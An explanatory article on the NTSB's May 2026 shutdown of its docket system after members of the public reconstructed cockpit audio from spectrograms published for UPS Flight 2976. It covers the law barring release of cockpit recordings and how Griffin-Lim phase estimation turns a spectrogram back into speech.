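# The NTSB's May 2026 docket shutdown and file review after the UPS Flight 2976 audio reconstruction

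## The crash, the hearing and the public docket

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the independent US agency that investigates transportation accidents and recommends safety changes. It collects factual reports and evidence from an investigation in a public file called a docket, which anyone can search and read on a website called the docket system. In May 2026 the NTSB opened the docket for UPS Flight 2976, a cargo plane that had crashed in Louisville, Kentucky, the previous November. One document contained images of sound from the cockpit, and members of the public used them to reconstruct approximate audio of the pilots' voices. Federal law prohibits the NTSB from releasing cockpit recordings, and according to its *Docket Status* notice, the agency took the whole docket system offline while it examined the problem.

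### UPS Flight 2976

The plane, bound for Honolulu, was an MD-11F, the freighter version of a three-engine wide-body jet that McDonnell Douglas built before it merged with Boeing. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the takeoff on 4 November 2025 was uneventful until the pilots raised the nose, at about 5:14 p.m. The left engine and its pylon, the structure that holds the engine to the wing, then broke away. The engine caught fire as it passed over the fuselage, and a second fire burned on the wing where the pylon had been. The plane climbed to only about 30 feet. It cleared the blast fence beyond the runway, struck the roof of a UPS warehouse with its left landing gear, and then hit a storage yard and two more buildings, one of them a petroleum recycling facility.

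All three pilots and 12 people on the ground died, and 23 others on the ground were injured. One of the 12 died 51 days after the crash, which is why the preliminary report and some other NTSB pages give 11 deaths on the ground.

Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) traces the engine's loss to fatigue cracking that began in a bearing inside the pylon and ended when the lugs securing the pylon to the wing fractured. The NTSB rules on the cause only in its final report.

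Investigators recovered both of the plane's recorders. The cockpit voice recorder (CVR), a crash-protected device that records speech and other sound in the cockpit, held about two hours and four minutes of audio, including the entire accident flight. The Board convened a group of qualified people from the organizations taking part in the investigation to transcribe the relevant speech. The NTSB may publish the transcript, but it keeps the recording itself under much closer control. NPR's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* describes soundproofed rooms at the Board's headquarters where staff analyze recordings and prepare transcripts.

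### The Board and its hearings

Congress charges the NTSB with investigating every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents in other kinds of transport. The Board ends each investigation by determining the probable cause and, where it sees a need, issuing safety recommendations. It does not determine legal liability. In *Opening Remarks at the NTSB Investigative Hearing on UPS Flight 2976*, the Board's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy (2026), ruled out questions about fault or outside litigation.

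The Board gets much of the expertise for an investigation from organizations it calls parties. For the Louisville crash, it invited the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, as well as UPS, Boeing, the engine maker GE Aerospace and two unions. Some of these had designed, operated or overseen the aircraft, and they know things the Board could not easily learn elsewhere. They also have a stake in its conclusions, so it matters that outsiders can read the evidence.

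An investigative hearing is a public session at which the Board takes sworn testimony on issues its investigators have chosen. The Board holds one only when it considers it necessary. The UPS hearing took place on 19 and 20 May 2026 in the Board's Washington boardroom and was livestreamed. The NTSB's *2026 UPS Hearing Agenda* (2026) devoted the first day to defect reporting: what mechanics look for, what an airline passes on to the manufacturer and the regulator, and what those two tell operators in return. The second day covered the design and certification of the pylon.

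NTSB technical staff questioned the witnesses first, followed by the parties, who had five minutes each per round, and then the Board members. The five parties were Boeing, the FAA, the Teamsters union's airline division, UPS, and the maintenance company ST Engineering San Antonio Aerospace. Homendy did not allow cross-examination in the legal sense, but she said that difficult questions should be asked.

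This kind of questioning relies on documents. Each document, image or video placed in a docket is an exhibit, and at a hearing the exhibits become part of the formal record. For example, the NTSB's *Group Chairman's Sound Spectrum Study* (2002), labeled Exhibit 12-B, is a 15-page analysis of the cockpit recording from American Airlines Flight 587, which crashed in New York in November 2001.

The NTSB opens a docket before the final report so that people following a hearing can see the papers the witnesses are discussing. A Board spokesperson explained the practice to CNN by saying, "We show our work." The chair said in closing remarks (NTSB, 2026) that the Board aimed to finish within 12 to 18 months of the accident, which meant May 2027 at the latest. Without an early docket, families, airlines still flying the MD-11 and everyone else would have had little until then beyond a short preliminary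 report and occasional updates.

The Board also opens dockets early without a hearing. In December 2019, ten months after an Atlas Air cargo jet crashed into Trinity Bay in Texas, the NTSB (2019) released more than 3,000 pages from its ongoing investigation, including a CVR transcript and a sound spectrum study. The agency warned that the docket held only facts and that readers should not draw conclusions from it about how or why the crash happened.

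### The docket rule

*Public docket* (2015), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations (49 CFR 845.31), the official compilation of US agency rules, requires the NTSB to keep a docket. The docket must include factual information about the accident or incident, findings that parties propose to the Board, petitions asking the Board to reconsider or modify its conclusions, other parties' comments on these, and the Board's rulings.

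A docket can contain arguments as well as facts, although the Board's announcements suggest otherwise. Investigators posted further documents on 1 July 2026, after the Louisville hearing. *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew* (Funk, 2026) reported that UPS had defended itself in its submission to the Board. UPS said it had not required the enhanced inspections because Boeing had wrongly advised that a failed bearing would not endanger the flight. This is one party's account of who was responsible, so readers need to treat it differently from a laboratory report.

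The rule requires the NTSB to establish the docket "following the accident or incident" and to add material as it becomes available, but it sets no deadline. If there is a hearing, the exhibits must go into the docket. A companion rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Records from accident investigations* (2021), instead directs the Board to compile a public docket "upon completion of an accident investigation." In the Atlas Air and UPS cases, the Board followed the first rule by opening the docket during the investigation and then adding to it.

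The last paragraph of section 845.31 requires the Board to make the docket available "to any person for review" and lists the NTSB website as the place to find the records. Readers do not need professional standing, a stated reason, or a request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law through which people ordinarily ask US agencies for records. The Code of Federal Regulations encourages people to look through the public docket before filing a FOIA request.

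The rules are less clear about how much the Board must put in a docket. An earlier version, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public docket* at section 845.50, called for "all factual information concerning the accident." The現 text no longer includes the word "all." The companion rule covers investigators' factual reports and the documents and exhibits that "the agency deemed pertinent," which leaves the selection to the Board. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2009), the investigator-in-charge, the official who runs the individual case, decided what was pertinent. The Board must therefore let anyone read a docket but has considerable discretion over what goes into it. Section 845.31 has no provision for closing a docket once it is open.

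### From a Washington office to a website

Under the earlier rule, people reviewed dockets at the Board's office in Washington. On 1 June 2009, the Board began releasing all its accident dockets on its website, where they were at first listed by mode of transport. Wood (2009), in *NTSB expands accident reports online*, described the step as part of the agency's plan to improve its handling of FOIA and as a response to laws and executive orders that promoted electronic access to government records. The acting chairman, Mark Rosenker, said that easy access could only enhance the Board's reputation for thorough investigation (AINonline, 2009).

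The NTSB's search page now lets users look up an accident by its identification number, or by its place, date and mode of transport (aviation, railroad, highway, marine, pipeline or hazardous materials). When the NTSB closed the website in May 2026 over a problem that began with a cockpit recording, readers also lost access to files on train derailments, ship collisions and pipeline explosions.

Reporters are the most visible readers of NTSB dockets. Aviation Week used the hearing's testimony and documents to reconstruct a history of 10 earlier failures of the same kind of bearing on MD-11s, only seven of which had been reported to Boeing. Pilots use dockets to learn from other crews' accidents. In *UPS 1354 CVR Transcript* (2014), a thread on the Airline Pilot Central forums, one pilot asks for the human performance report on an earlier UPS crash and another explains step by step how to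 find it in the docket.

Lawyers have a particular reason to read docket files. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), NTSB employees who testify in lawsuits may speak only to the facts they gathered, including the evaluations in their factual reports, and may not give expert opinions. People suing over an accident therefore have to hire their own experts, and the factual reports in the docket are an obvious place for those experts to start. Hobbyists and independent engineers read the files too. One of them, the YouTuber Scott Manley, noticed that someone might be able to reconstruct audio from the sound analysis in the UPS docket.

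### What the UPS docket held

The Board opened the docket, number DCA26MA024, on the morning of 19 May 2026, as the hearing began. Accounts of its size differ. The Associated Press report *NTSB shares video of engine falling off UPS plane* (Funk, 2026) gave a count of more than 2,000 pages. CNN's *A PDF let the internet hear the final words in the cockpit* (Skores) described thousands of pages of reports, and *NTSB releases video of engine falling off UPS cargo jet*, from the trade site JustHelicopters, put the figure at 6,000. The Associated Press figure is the safest to rely on, and "more than 2,000" does not strictly rule out 6,000.

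Most of the docket was routine investigative material, such as factual reports and photographs, along with biographies of the hearing's witnesses. Some details were new to the public. Funk reported, for example, that the plane flew that day only because the one originally assigned to the flight had a fuel leak. Airport surveillance video of the engine coming off the wing drew the most attention at first. The preliminary report in November had included still frames from such footage.

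The docket also contained a transcript of the cockpit voice recording and a PDF analysing its sound, with spectrograms. A spectrogram, which the Board calls "sound spectrum imagery," is an image of sound with time on one axis, frequency on the other, and brightness or colour showing strength.

Investigators had made the spectrograms to help identify the source of a high-pitched ringing on the recording, which started just after the plane's nose came up. A spectrogram shows the pitch of a sound and how it changes from moment to moment, so an analyst can compare it with sounds from a known source. A transcript is of little help for this because it records only words. The Board had also made recordings during tests on another aircraft, and the audio that members of the public later computed from the PDF included some of these as well as the last 30 seconds of the flight.

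Sound spectrum studies were routine at the NTSB. Its *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigation* (2019) has a section on them, alongside sections on transcription and the factual report. Investigators still had not identified the ringing when NPR reported on the case on 30 May, ten days after the hearing ended.

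## What the law forbids the NTSB to release

Section 1114(c) of the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* bars the NTSB from making public "any part of" a cockpit voice or video recording, or of a transcript of what the flight crew and ground stations said, from an accident or incident it investigates. Congress last changed the subsection in 2018, according to the amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Disclosure, availability, and use of information*.

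### What the Board must publish, and when

The ban covers both audio and transcripts, but the law makes a large exception for transcripts. The Board must publish any part of a transcript that it alone judges relevant to the accident. Audio has no such exception, so the Board cannot release even a short clip, whether or not the pilots' families consent.

The Board must publish the relevant transcript at the time of its public hearing. If it holds no hearing, as in the Atlas Air case, it must publish the transcript when it places a majority of the other factual reports in the docket. The UPS hearing began on 19 May 2026, 196 days after the crash, so the transcript became due that day.

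Subsection (d) applies the same rules to voice and video recorders on trains, ships and road vehicles. Any legal doubt about releasing images of cockpit sound therefore also covers images of sound from a locomotive cab or a ship's bridge.

Section 1114(a) requires the Board, on request, to give the public a copy of any record it holds, unless one of the listed exceptions or another law protects the record. The Board therefore generally needs some other legal ground to withhold a document that the cockpit ban doesn't cover.

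### Delta Flight 1141 and the law before it

In *Public Law 97-309* (1982), a short act mainly about aviation insurance, Congress ordered the NTSB to withhold cockpit recordings and transcriptions "in whole or in part." The Board still had to publish the relevant parts of a transcript at its public hearing and no later than 60 days after the accident. Under that deadline, the UPS transcript would have been due on 3 January 2026. The act predates the 1988 crash of Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 by six years, although NPR traces the ban to that crash. Robert Sumwalt, who chaired the Board from 2017 to 2021, does the same in an article for Informa Markets.

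The 1982 law did not stop leaks. The official transcript from a Continental Airlines jet that crashed in Denver in November 1987 left out remarks about a flight attendant. The Denver Post published them the following year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Crash Investigators Talk With Flight 1141's Injured Co-Pilot*.

Before takeoff from Dallas-Fort Worth in August 1988, the crew of Delta Flight 1141 joked with a flight attendant that they ought to discuss her colleagues' dating habits so that reporters would have something to use if the plane crashed. It crashed minutes later because the pilots had not set the flaps and slats for takeoff. Fourteen people died, but the three men in the cockpit survived. The NTSB left the conversation out of its transcript as irrelevant. Deseret News' *Flight 1141 crew joked about dating habits* put the omission at 10 minutes of a 30-minute recording,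 while Sumwalt puts it at nearly eight minutes.

The missing conversation became public in August 1989, when television viewers heard the tape. Accounts differ on how this happened. Sumwalt describes a year-long FOIA fight in which a Dallas television station won an order against the Board. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) mentions only that a Texas judge's order led to the tape's release. A FOIA victory is hard to reconcile with the 1982 law, which applied "notwithstanding any other provision of law," so the order may have come from another kind of court case.

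The Board's five members voted unanimously to express regret. One objected to "the lurid entertainment of the public," according to the Los Angeles Times' *P.M. BRIEFING : Release of Air Crash Tapes Opposed*. The FAA and the Air Line Pilots Association, a union, wanted a law to keep such tapes secret, and the Board signaled its support.

Congress responded with the *Independent Safety Board Act Amendments of 1990*. The act repeated the existing ban almost word for word and replaced the 60-day deadline with the present timing rules. Its main addition was limits on what courts could release. Delta 1141 therefore explains why Congress limited the courts, but the Board had already been under a ban since 1982. Congress extended the rules to video recorders and surface vehicles in 2000 and dealt with still images from video in 2018.

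### The reasons for secrecy

The NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)* attributes the ban to the "highly sensitive nature" of what people say in a cockpit. The microphone also picks up private talk unrelated to flying. After the UPS reconstructions appeared, Homendy said in a post quoted by NPR that the ban exists to protect privacy, preserve the integrity of investigations, and respect victims and their families.

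The argument about investigations is partly about candor. The Board needs pilots to accept being recorded and their unions to help interpret the recordings, and both may become less willing if the audio can end up on television. Sumwalt flew with a captain who always put a rubber crutch tip over the microphone, presumably to keep his conversations private. This is only one anecdote, from before Sumwalt joined the Board, but it shows that a pilot who distrusts the recorder can defeat it.

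Being recorded can also improve behavior. Sumwalt thinks the microphone may have made him a more disciplined pilot, because he did not want his family to read about unprofessional conduct in the moments before a fatal crash. He was worried about the transcript, so publishing transcripts may give pilots much of this incentive even if the audio is not released.

In January 2000, ABC aired parts of the cockpit tape from the 1995 American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, and the NTSB's chairman condemned the broadcast. A crash lawyer replied in the essay *NTSB Chairman Fails to Understand Why Privacy Relating to Cockpit Voice Recorder* (2000) that the tape showed the crew breaking the rules of sensible operation in mountainous terrain, and that hiding such evidence makes flying less safe.

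Delta 1141 partly supports this objection. The Board first treated the crew's conversation as irrelevant, but its final report concluded that extensive talk unrelated to their duties had reduced their vigilance. Readers of the original transcript could not have known how long the conversation went on or what it was about. A fuller transcript would have shown both without the audio, which mainly adds tone of voice. Manley told NPR that the UPS pilots sounded calmer in the reconstruction than he had expected from the transcript, and more professional as a result.

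When President Bush signed the 1990 amendments, he wanted to protect the material from "sensationalism" but also wanted courts to give people suing over accidents prompt and complete disclosure (Bush, 1990, *Statement Signing Independent Safety Board Act*).

### How the Board handles a recording

The Board's internal rules for recordings are much more detailed than the statute. Under the NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigations* (2019), nobody may play a CVR at the crash site or at the airline. Staff send it to the laboratory in Washington, where a specialist copies the recording. Staff may never play the recording over the telephone or email its contents. Only the specialist, two office directors and the investigator-in-charge have automatic permission to listen. Even as chairman, with a top-secret clearance, Sumwalt could not enter the recorder laboratory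 without an escort.

The group that prepares the transcript usually includes people from the FAA, the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union. Each member signs a log and a nondisclosure agreement. They may take notes only on blue paper that the Board hands out, and staff count the sheets and destroy them at the end of the day. Sumwalt recalls that members had to leave their phones in lockers, but the handbook lets them use mobile devices to consult manuals, though not to call or text.

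The group first hears the whole recording without a break, then works through it phrase by phrase, sometimes word by word. The chairman types what the members hear, and the text appears on monitors for them to read. They try to agree on each entry, but the transcript may record a disagreement. They also have to avoid interpretation, so they describe even a noise they can identify as a "sound similar to" something. The published version replaces names and swear words with symbols.

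The group transcribes all the conversation in its assigned portion of the recording, without judging relevance, and the two office directors then decide what to remove. Pilots who survive an accident cannot join the group. The Board may let them listen afterwards as a courtesy and can note their comments in the factual report, but it will not change the transcript.

The handbook treats a sound spectrum study as a separate investigation, which a specialist often carries out alone. It covers who orders the study and who may take part, but not whether the resulting images can go in a docket. Its section on public release covers only the CVR factual report and the transcript. The rules required investigators to guard the audio very closely, but not to check whether an image of it was safe to publish.

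### Whether a spectrogram is part of a recording

Section 1114 does not define "recording," so the legal status of the UPS images depends on how far the words "any part of" reach.

The simplest argument that the ban covers spectrograms is that a computer makes them directly from the recording and they preserve much of the sound. If people can recover intelligible speech from a spectrogram, publishing it discloses what Congress wanted to keep private. It would be odd if the Board could avoid the ban by changing the file format.

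The exceptions in the statute give some support to the reading that the ban covers material derived from a recording. Congress expressly provided for the release of relevant transcripts, written descriptions of video, and still images from video, but did not mention pictures of sound. A lawyer could argue that Congress would not have needed to mention written descriptions and still images unless the ban already covered derived material. But the same provision also requires the Board to publish material, and Congress may have listed these items simply to make the Board release them.

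In the closest court case, a law firm used FOIA to request a passenger's phone video of a cockpit, and the Board refused to release it. A federal district court in Pennsylvania sided with the Board, according to the Justice Department's summary, *Wolk Law Firm v. NTSB* (2019). The court reasoned that the law prohibits disclosure of recordings made of the cockpit, and that "the manner of recording is immaterial." A judge who applied the same reasoning to a spectrogram would probably care more about what it revealed than about its file type. But the phone video was plainly a recording, so the court did not have to decide when an analysis of a recording counts as part of the recording. Other courts do not have to follow a district court's decision.

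The argument that the ban does not cover spectrograms starts with the ordinary meaning of "recording." A recording is something people play, and a spectrogram is a chart that an analyst makes from it. Section 1114(c) also lets the Board refer to cockpit recorder "information" in safety recommendations. Congress could have used that broader term in the ban, but it chose "recording" and "transcript."

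*Chevron and FOIA Exemption 3 Statutes*, a legal scholar's Notice & Comment critique of the phone decision, gives a different reason to read the ban narrowly. It notes that Congress wrote "recorder recording" where "recording" would have been enough, apparently to limit the ban to equipment installed in cockpits. That reading would exclude a passenger's phone from the ban, but it does little to exclude the UPS images, because their source was an installed recorder.

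The Board's practice is better evidence for the narrow reading. It had published images of cockpit sound for many years, apparently without treating them as forbidden. The NTSB exhibit on American Airlines Flight 587 contains spectrograms from the cockpit area microphone and waveforms from three recorder channels with transcript words underneath.

Not all of the older images were comparable, though. For most of the Flight 587 spectrograms, the analyst removed sound above 100 hertz to look for vibration in the airframe, which also removed most of what makes speech intelligible. A footnote in the exhibit gives "voiceprint" as another name for a spectrogram, so the Board evidently knew that these images could represent voices, but it may not have expected anyone to turn one back into speech.

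Past practice also would not bind a court. In 2024, the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, the doctrine under which judges often accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. A judge might still give some weight to a consistent practice, but would have to decide independently what the statute means.

As far as is publicly known, no court has ruled on whether the law forbids releasing a spectrogram, and neither the Board nor an outside lawyer has published an analysis of the question. In its shutdown notice, the NTSB cited the ban on releasing cockpit audio but did not address whether the image itself broke the law. CNN, as quoted in Slashdot's *NTSB Wants PDF Removed After It Exposed Final Cockpit Audio*, reported that the Board was checking the docket for other privacy risks "now that we understand the possibility of a digital recreation." Manley, an engineer, has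 said that the Board should not have published the images, but he was not giving a legal opinion.

The argument that the ban covers an image seems stronger when the image is detailed enough to yield recognizable speech, and weak when it shows only a narrow band of engine noise or vibration. A rule based on what people can recover from an image would fit the ban's purpose, but it would be awkward to apply because an image that was harmless in 2002 might become unlawful to publish as software improved.

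The Board cannot release an image that the ban covers. It may have to release other images on request, though it could try to withhold them under FOIA's separate exemption for personal privacy. The court in the phone case let the Board use that exemption to withhold death-scene photographs and autopsy reports, partly because of the interests of the victims' relatives.

### Whom the ban binds

The ban on releasing cockpit recordings applies to "the Board." Section 1114's rules on foreign investigations and on safety information that companies volunteer also restrict any agency that receives information from the Board, but the cockpit recording ban does not. It also does not mention airlines, broadcasters or members of the public.

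The Board uses its own rules and agreements to control other people who hear a recording. An employee who releases CVR information without permission can face discipline. An organization that breaks the rules for parties can lose its place in the investigation.

The Board eventually returns the original recording, normally to the aircraft's owner or operator. The handbook generally requires staff to wait until the investigation is over. According to Sumwalt, no law then prohibits the owner from releasing the audio. UPS could therefore be free to publish the recording that the Board must keep secret, unless a court order or private agreement prevented it.

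### Release through courts and Congress

Under Section 1154 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, parties to a lawsuit normally cannot obtain a cockpit recording through discovery, the process of demanding evidence before trial. A judge can make an exception after listening to the recording in private. The judge must find that the available transcript does not give the party enough information for a fair trial, and that the recording is necessary to provide that information.

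If the judge allows access, a protective order must limit use of the recording to that case and access to people who need it. The court can admit the recording as evidence only under seal, to prevent its use for any other purpose. However, Sumwalt writes that courts have occasionally played recordings in open session, although judges more often listen in chambers before deciding whether the jury and spectators may hear them.

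A FOIA lawsuit does not get around these limits. In *McGilvra v. NTSB*, a 1993 case over a request for the cockpit tape from United Airlines Flight 585, a federal judge recognized section 1114(c) as a law that exempts material from FOIA (Carrigan, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*). The court in the phone case agreed, and it also held that the fair-trial exception in section 1154 applies to litigation over crashes, not to FOIA suits. Notice & Comment found that the Board used section 1114(c) to withhold records five times in the fiscal year that ended in September 2018.

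Members of Congress can listen to cockpit recordings because the statute forbids only public disclosure. In February 2026, Shepardson reported for Reuters that Senator Ted Cruz had heard the recordings from the January 2025 collision between an American Airlines jet and an Army helicopter. Cruz was arranging a closed session so that other senators on the Commerce Committee could hear them alongside a recreation of the crash.

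### People who make or post a reconstruction

Section 1114(c) does not prohibit a private person from computing audio from a published image or posting the result. The limits in section 1154 apply to evidence in court cases. The civil penalties for aviation violations in section 1155 apply to four listed provisions, which do not include section 1114. The people who used the UPS file had downloaded it from a public website and had not signed the Board's nondisclosure agreement.

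Manley told NPR that he regretted speculating in public about something that could have "serious legal consequences," but he did not identify a law that anyone had broken. Another law might still apply. Relatives might try to bring a privacy claim under state law, for example, but privacy rights often end at death, and the First Amendment gives considerable protection to people who publish lawfully obtained material of public concern. Homendy called the posts "disgusting" and urged social media platforms to remove them, but section 1114 does not give the Board power to order their removal.

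## Why a picture of sound could be turned back into speech

NTSB investigators made the images in the UPS docket because listening alone was not enough to trace the unidentified ringing in the cockpit.

### What investigators look for in cockpit sound

Under the NTSB handbook, the group that transcribes a recording may link a noise to a specific event only if someone could recognize the noise without hearing the rest of the recording. For harder cases, the investigator-in-charge can order a sound spectrum study, which measures how much energy the sound has at each frequency. Under ideal conditions, a study can reveal an engine's speed, the noise of meshing gears, or the plane's speed over the ground.

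Sumwalt, the former chairman, gives examples in his Informa Markets article. A Learjet 60 that overran a runway in South Carolina in 2008 had no flight data recorder, so investigators worked out its engine speed from the sound. They also calculated its ground speed by timing the tires as they rolled over the grooves in the runway. In the Atlas Air case, they found that a click was consistent with the sound of the go-around switch, which pilots use when they abandon a landing. Investigators often identify a sound by recording a known one on a similar aircraft and comparing it with the one from the accident.

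A study can even find vibrations too low for the recorder to capture directly. After the crash of American Airlines Flight 587, the NTSB looked for shaking in the airframe, which in a large airliner normally occurs at 5 to 15 hertz (cycles per second). The recorder was specified only for frequencies of 200 hertz and above, so the analysts measured how the hiss of passing air grew louder and softer, and found a vibration of 6 to 12 hertz. They used only the hiss above about 2,000 hertz to keep voices and other cockpit sounds out of the measurement.

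In the UPS case, the test aircraft was another MD-11, according to Jalopnik's *Crashed UPS Plane's Flight Crew's Final Words Extracted From A PDF*. According to a passage from the Board's study quoted by users of the programming forum Hacker News, the ringing was at about 6,350 hertz, started at 17:13:05.5 and varied in strength until the recording ended. The passage also describes a tone at about 2,100 hertz that investigators could not identify.

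No published account connects the ringing to the bell that Board member Todd Inman described to reporters a few days after the crash, and the two may be unrelated. *'Repeating bell' heard during UPS plane take off before crash* (Associated Press, 2025) reports that the bell sounded repeatedly for 25 seconds and, like the ringing, continued until the end of the recording.

The ringing was hard to illustrate without also showing speech. It lasted until the recording ended, so an image of all of it also covered whatever the crew said in those seconds. The 2,100-hertz tone was in the middle of the range that carries speech, which on a traditional telephone line is roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz. A chart that ran from one tone to the other therefore included part of the pilots' voices.

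### What a spectrogram keeps and what it drops

A digital recording is a long list of numbers, or samples, each of which gives the strength of the microphone signal at one instant. To make a spectrogram, a computer takes short, overlapping stretches of this list, known as windows, and works out how much of each frequency is present in each window. The calculation is the short-time Fourier transform (STFT):

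$$X(m,k)=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x[n+mH]\,w[n]\,e^{-2\pi i kn/N}$$

Here $x$ is the list of samples and $N$ is the number of samples in a window. Each window starts $H$ samples after the previous one, and $m$ is the window's number in the sequence. The function $w$ fades the sound in and out at the edges of the window so that the cut doesn't add a click. The last factor, $e^{-2\pi i kn/N}$, is a pure tone that completes $k$ cycles within the window. Multiplying the sound by this tone and adding up the results gives a total that is large if the sound contains that frequency and near zero otherwise.

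The total is a complex number, which has both a size and an angle:

$$X(m,k)=|X(m,k)|\,e^{i\varphi(m,k)}$$

The size, $|X|$, is the magnitude, or how strong the tone is. The angle, $\varphi$, is the phase, or how far through its cycle the tone is when the window starts, such as at a crest or a trough.

A spectrogram has one column for each time window and one row for each frequency, and it shows only the magnitude at each point, not the phase. An analyst can usually identify what made a ringing sound without the phase, by looking at which frequencies are strong and how they change.

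Anyone who has both magnitude and phase can calculate the original samples. *From Spikes to Speech* (2025), a paper on simulating how cochlear implants sound, explains that direct inversion is impossible with magnitude alone. Aalto University's *The Griffin-Lim algorithm*, a chapter in an online textbook on speech processing, notes that nobody can recover a single complex number from its magnitude. But a large set of related magnitudes can contain enough information to recover the phases.

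Wrong phases do the most damage to abrupt sounds. A click consists of many tones whose crests coincide at one instant. Shuffling the phases while keeping the magnitudes moves those crests apart, which smears the click across the window. Wrong phases affect a held vowel much less because listeners recognize it mainly by which frequencies are strong. Speech with imperfect phases therefore tends to sound blurred or echoing, but people can often still understand it.

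### How much sound an image can hold

The following example is illustrative. Its settings are typical of speech processing and do not come from the UPS file.

Suppose a recording lasts 30 seconds and has 16,000 samples per second, which makes 480,000 samples. A window of 512 samples lasts 32 milliseconds and gives 257 rows of frequencies, spaced 31.25 hertz apart from zero to 8,000 hertz. If a new window starts every 10 milliseconds, the spectrogram has about 3,000 columns:

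$$3{,}000 \times 257 = 771{,}000$$

The spectrogram has about 771,000 magnitudes, or 1.6 for every sample in the sound, even though it has lost all the phases. It has more magnitudes than the sound has samples because the windows overlap. Each sample falls within about three windows, so it affects about three columns.

More than one sound can fit a spectrogram, even when the spectrogram has more numbers than the sound has samples. For example, flipping the sign of every sample leaves the spectrogram unchanged. This sign ambiguity is harmless because the two versions sound identical.

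A published image usually holds less than the full table of magnitudes. Converting the magnitudes to colors often loses little detail. If 256 shades cover 80 decibels, each step is about 0.3 decibels, less than the smallest change in loudness that most people notice. Shrinking the image loses more. If 3,000 columns are squeezed into 1,000 pixels, each pixel covers 30 milliseconds, and short consonants start to merge with the sounds around them. Sounds fainter than the level represented by the darkest shade disappear.

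A waveform, the more familiar jagged line that rises and falls with the sound, shows much less detail than a spectrogram of the same width. On a chart 3,000 pixels wide, each column would have to represent 160 samples and could show little more than the highest and lowest of them, so a reader could see when someone was speaking but could not recover the words. The spectrogram has 257 values in the same column. This is why the waveforms in the Flight 587 exhibit, which spread the last few minutes of the recording over eight charts, reveal much less of the speech than a detailed spectrogram would have.

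### Estimating the missing phase

Daniel Griffin and Jae Lim published the standard method for estimating phase in 1984. According to *A Flexible Online Framework for Projection-Based STFT Phase Retrieval* (2023), their method built on earlier work in optics. Optics has a similar problem because a detector records the brightness of light but not its phase.

The method depends on the overlap between windows. In the illustrative spectrogram above, a steady tone of 1,025 hertz would complete 10.25 cycles in the 10 milliseconds between the start of one window and the next, so its phase must move forward by a quarter of a cycle from each column to the next. Choosing a phase for the first column therefore determines the phase for all the others.

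The relative brightness of neighboring rows in the image also gives clues to the tone's exact frequency. The nearest rows are at 1,000 and 1,031.25 hertz, and the tone appears in both because a short window spreads energy into neighboring frequencies. The upper row is brighter because it is closer to the tone's frequency.

Speech is much more complicated than a steady tone, so the Griffin-Lim method estimates all the phases together rather than separately. It starts with random phases and improves them, looking for values whose magnitudes match the spectrogram and that are consistent, meaning that some real sound could have produced them. Random phases are not consistent because overlapping windows then imply different values for the same instant of sound.

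*Deep Griffin-Lim Iteration* (2019) writes each round of the method as a pair of corrections:

$$X^{[j+1]}=P_{\mathcal C}\big(P_{\mathcal A}(X^{[j]})\big)$$

The first correction, $P_{\mathcal A}$, restores the magnitudes from the spectrogram and keeps the current phases. The second, $P_{\mathcal C}$, converts the result into sound and back, which makes the overlapping windows consistent with one another. This conversion changes the magnitudes a little, so the next round restores them. Over many rounds, the changes become smaller.

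The method often settles on phases that are good but not correct. *GLA-Grad++* (2025) describes this as converging to a local minimum, a point where small changes no longer help even though a better answer exists elsewhere. In a pure-tone example from Aalto University's chapter, the method recovers a higher-frequency tone decently but gets stuck on a lower one. For a sample of real speech, the chapter describes the distortion as fairly easy to hear but the overall quality as good.

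These demonstrations start with exact magnitudes taken from a recording. Someone working from a picture has to estimate them from colored pixels, and there may be no sound that fits the estimates exactly. According to *Generative adversarial network-based approach to signal reconstruction from magnitude spectrograms* (2018), the method may never produce high-quality audio from an artificially created spectrogram, however long it runs. So a reconstruction from a PDF will probably sound worse than the textbook's example.

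Newer methods add knowledge of what speech usually sounds like. The basic method treats a voice, an engine and a doorbell the same way, and *Deep Griffin-Lim Iteration* identifies this as one reason for the method's low audio quality. That paper adds a trained neural network to the procedure, while *GLA-Grad++* uses Griffin-Lim to guide a diffusion model, a type of AI system that generates speech by gradually removing noise. These additions can make the audio clearer, but some of the details a listener hears may come from the model's training rather than the spectrogram.

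### From a social media post to a clip

On 20 May 2026, the second day of the UPS hearing, Scott Manley posted on X that the Board had released an image of a spectrogram even though it doesn't release cockpit recordings. He doubted that this was a good idea, "since you can probably reconstruct a lot of audio" from the image (quoted in Claburn, 2026, *Feds unwittingly leak pilots' pre-crash conversation*). Manley estimated that the image held megabytes of data. The original sound in the illustrative example above would take up just under one megabyte in the common 16-bit format. Manley's reasoning was valid, although the size of an image file is only a rough guide to how much sound it contains.

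Claburn describes the post as a warning to the agency, but it also reached Manley's followers, some of whom took it as a challenge. Manley later told NPR that he should have experimented more on his own or simply told the NTSB. He has since deleted the post, according to Jalopnik.

One of the followers was John McElhone, who runs a small company that makes electrical turbines and often uses AI tools to write code. He told NPR that he knew nothing about audio but had turned the spectrograms back into sound in about ten minutes. He did not put the result online, but other people posted theirs.

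According to Skores, the posted clip of the flight's last 30 seconds had background noise and echoes. Some of the noise was presumably in the cockpit, where the crew was dealing with a badly damaged plane. Echoes are expected when phases are badly estimated, although a hard-walled cockpit could also add some.

### What AI added

Homendy blamed "emerging technology" for the reconstructions. Claburn replied that the technology was at least 42 years old, and Jalopnik also pointed to the 1984 method. A Board spokesperson had told CNN that "nobody was aware that you can recreate audio from a picture." Engineers had been publishing research on the problem for decades, though the staff who prepared the docket may not have known that it was possible.

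One person who replied to the Board's 21 May announcement on X (NTSB, 2026) remembered an intern at a US Navy laboratory decoding a voice sample from a waveform printed on a business card, around 1990. The anecdote is unverified and involves a different kind of picture, but the idea of recovering sound from paper would not have surprised a signal-processing engineer at that time.

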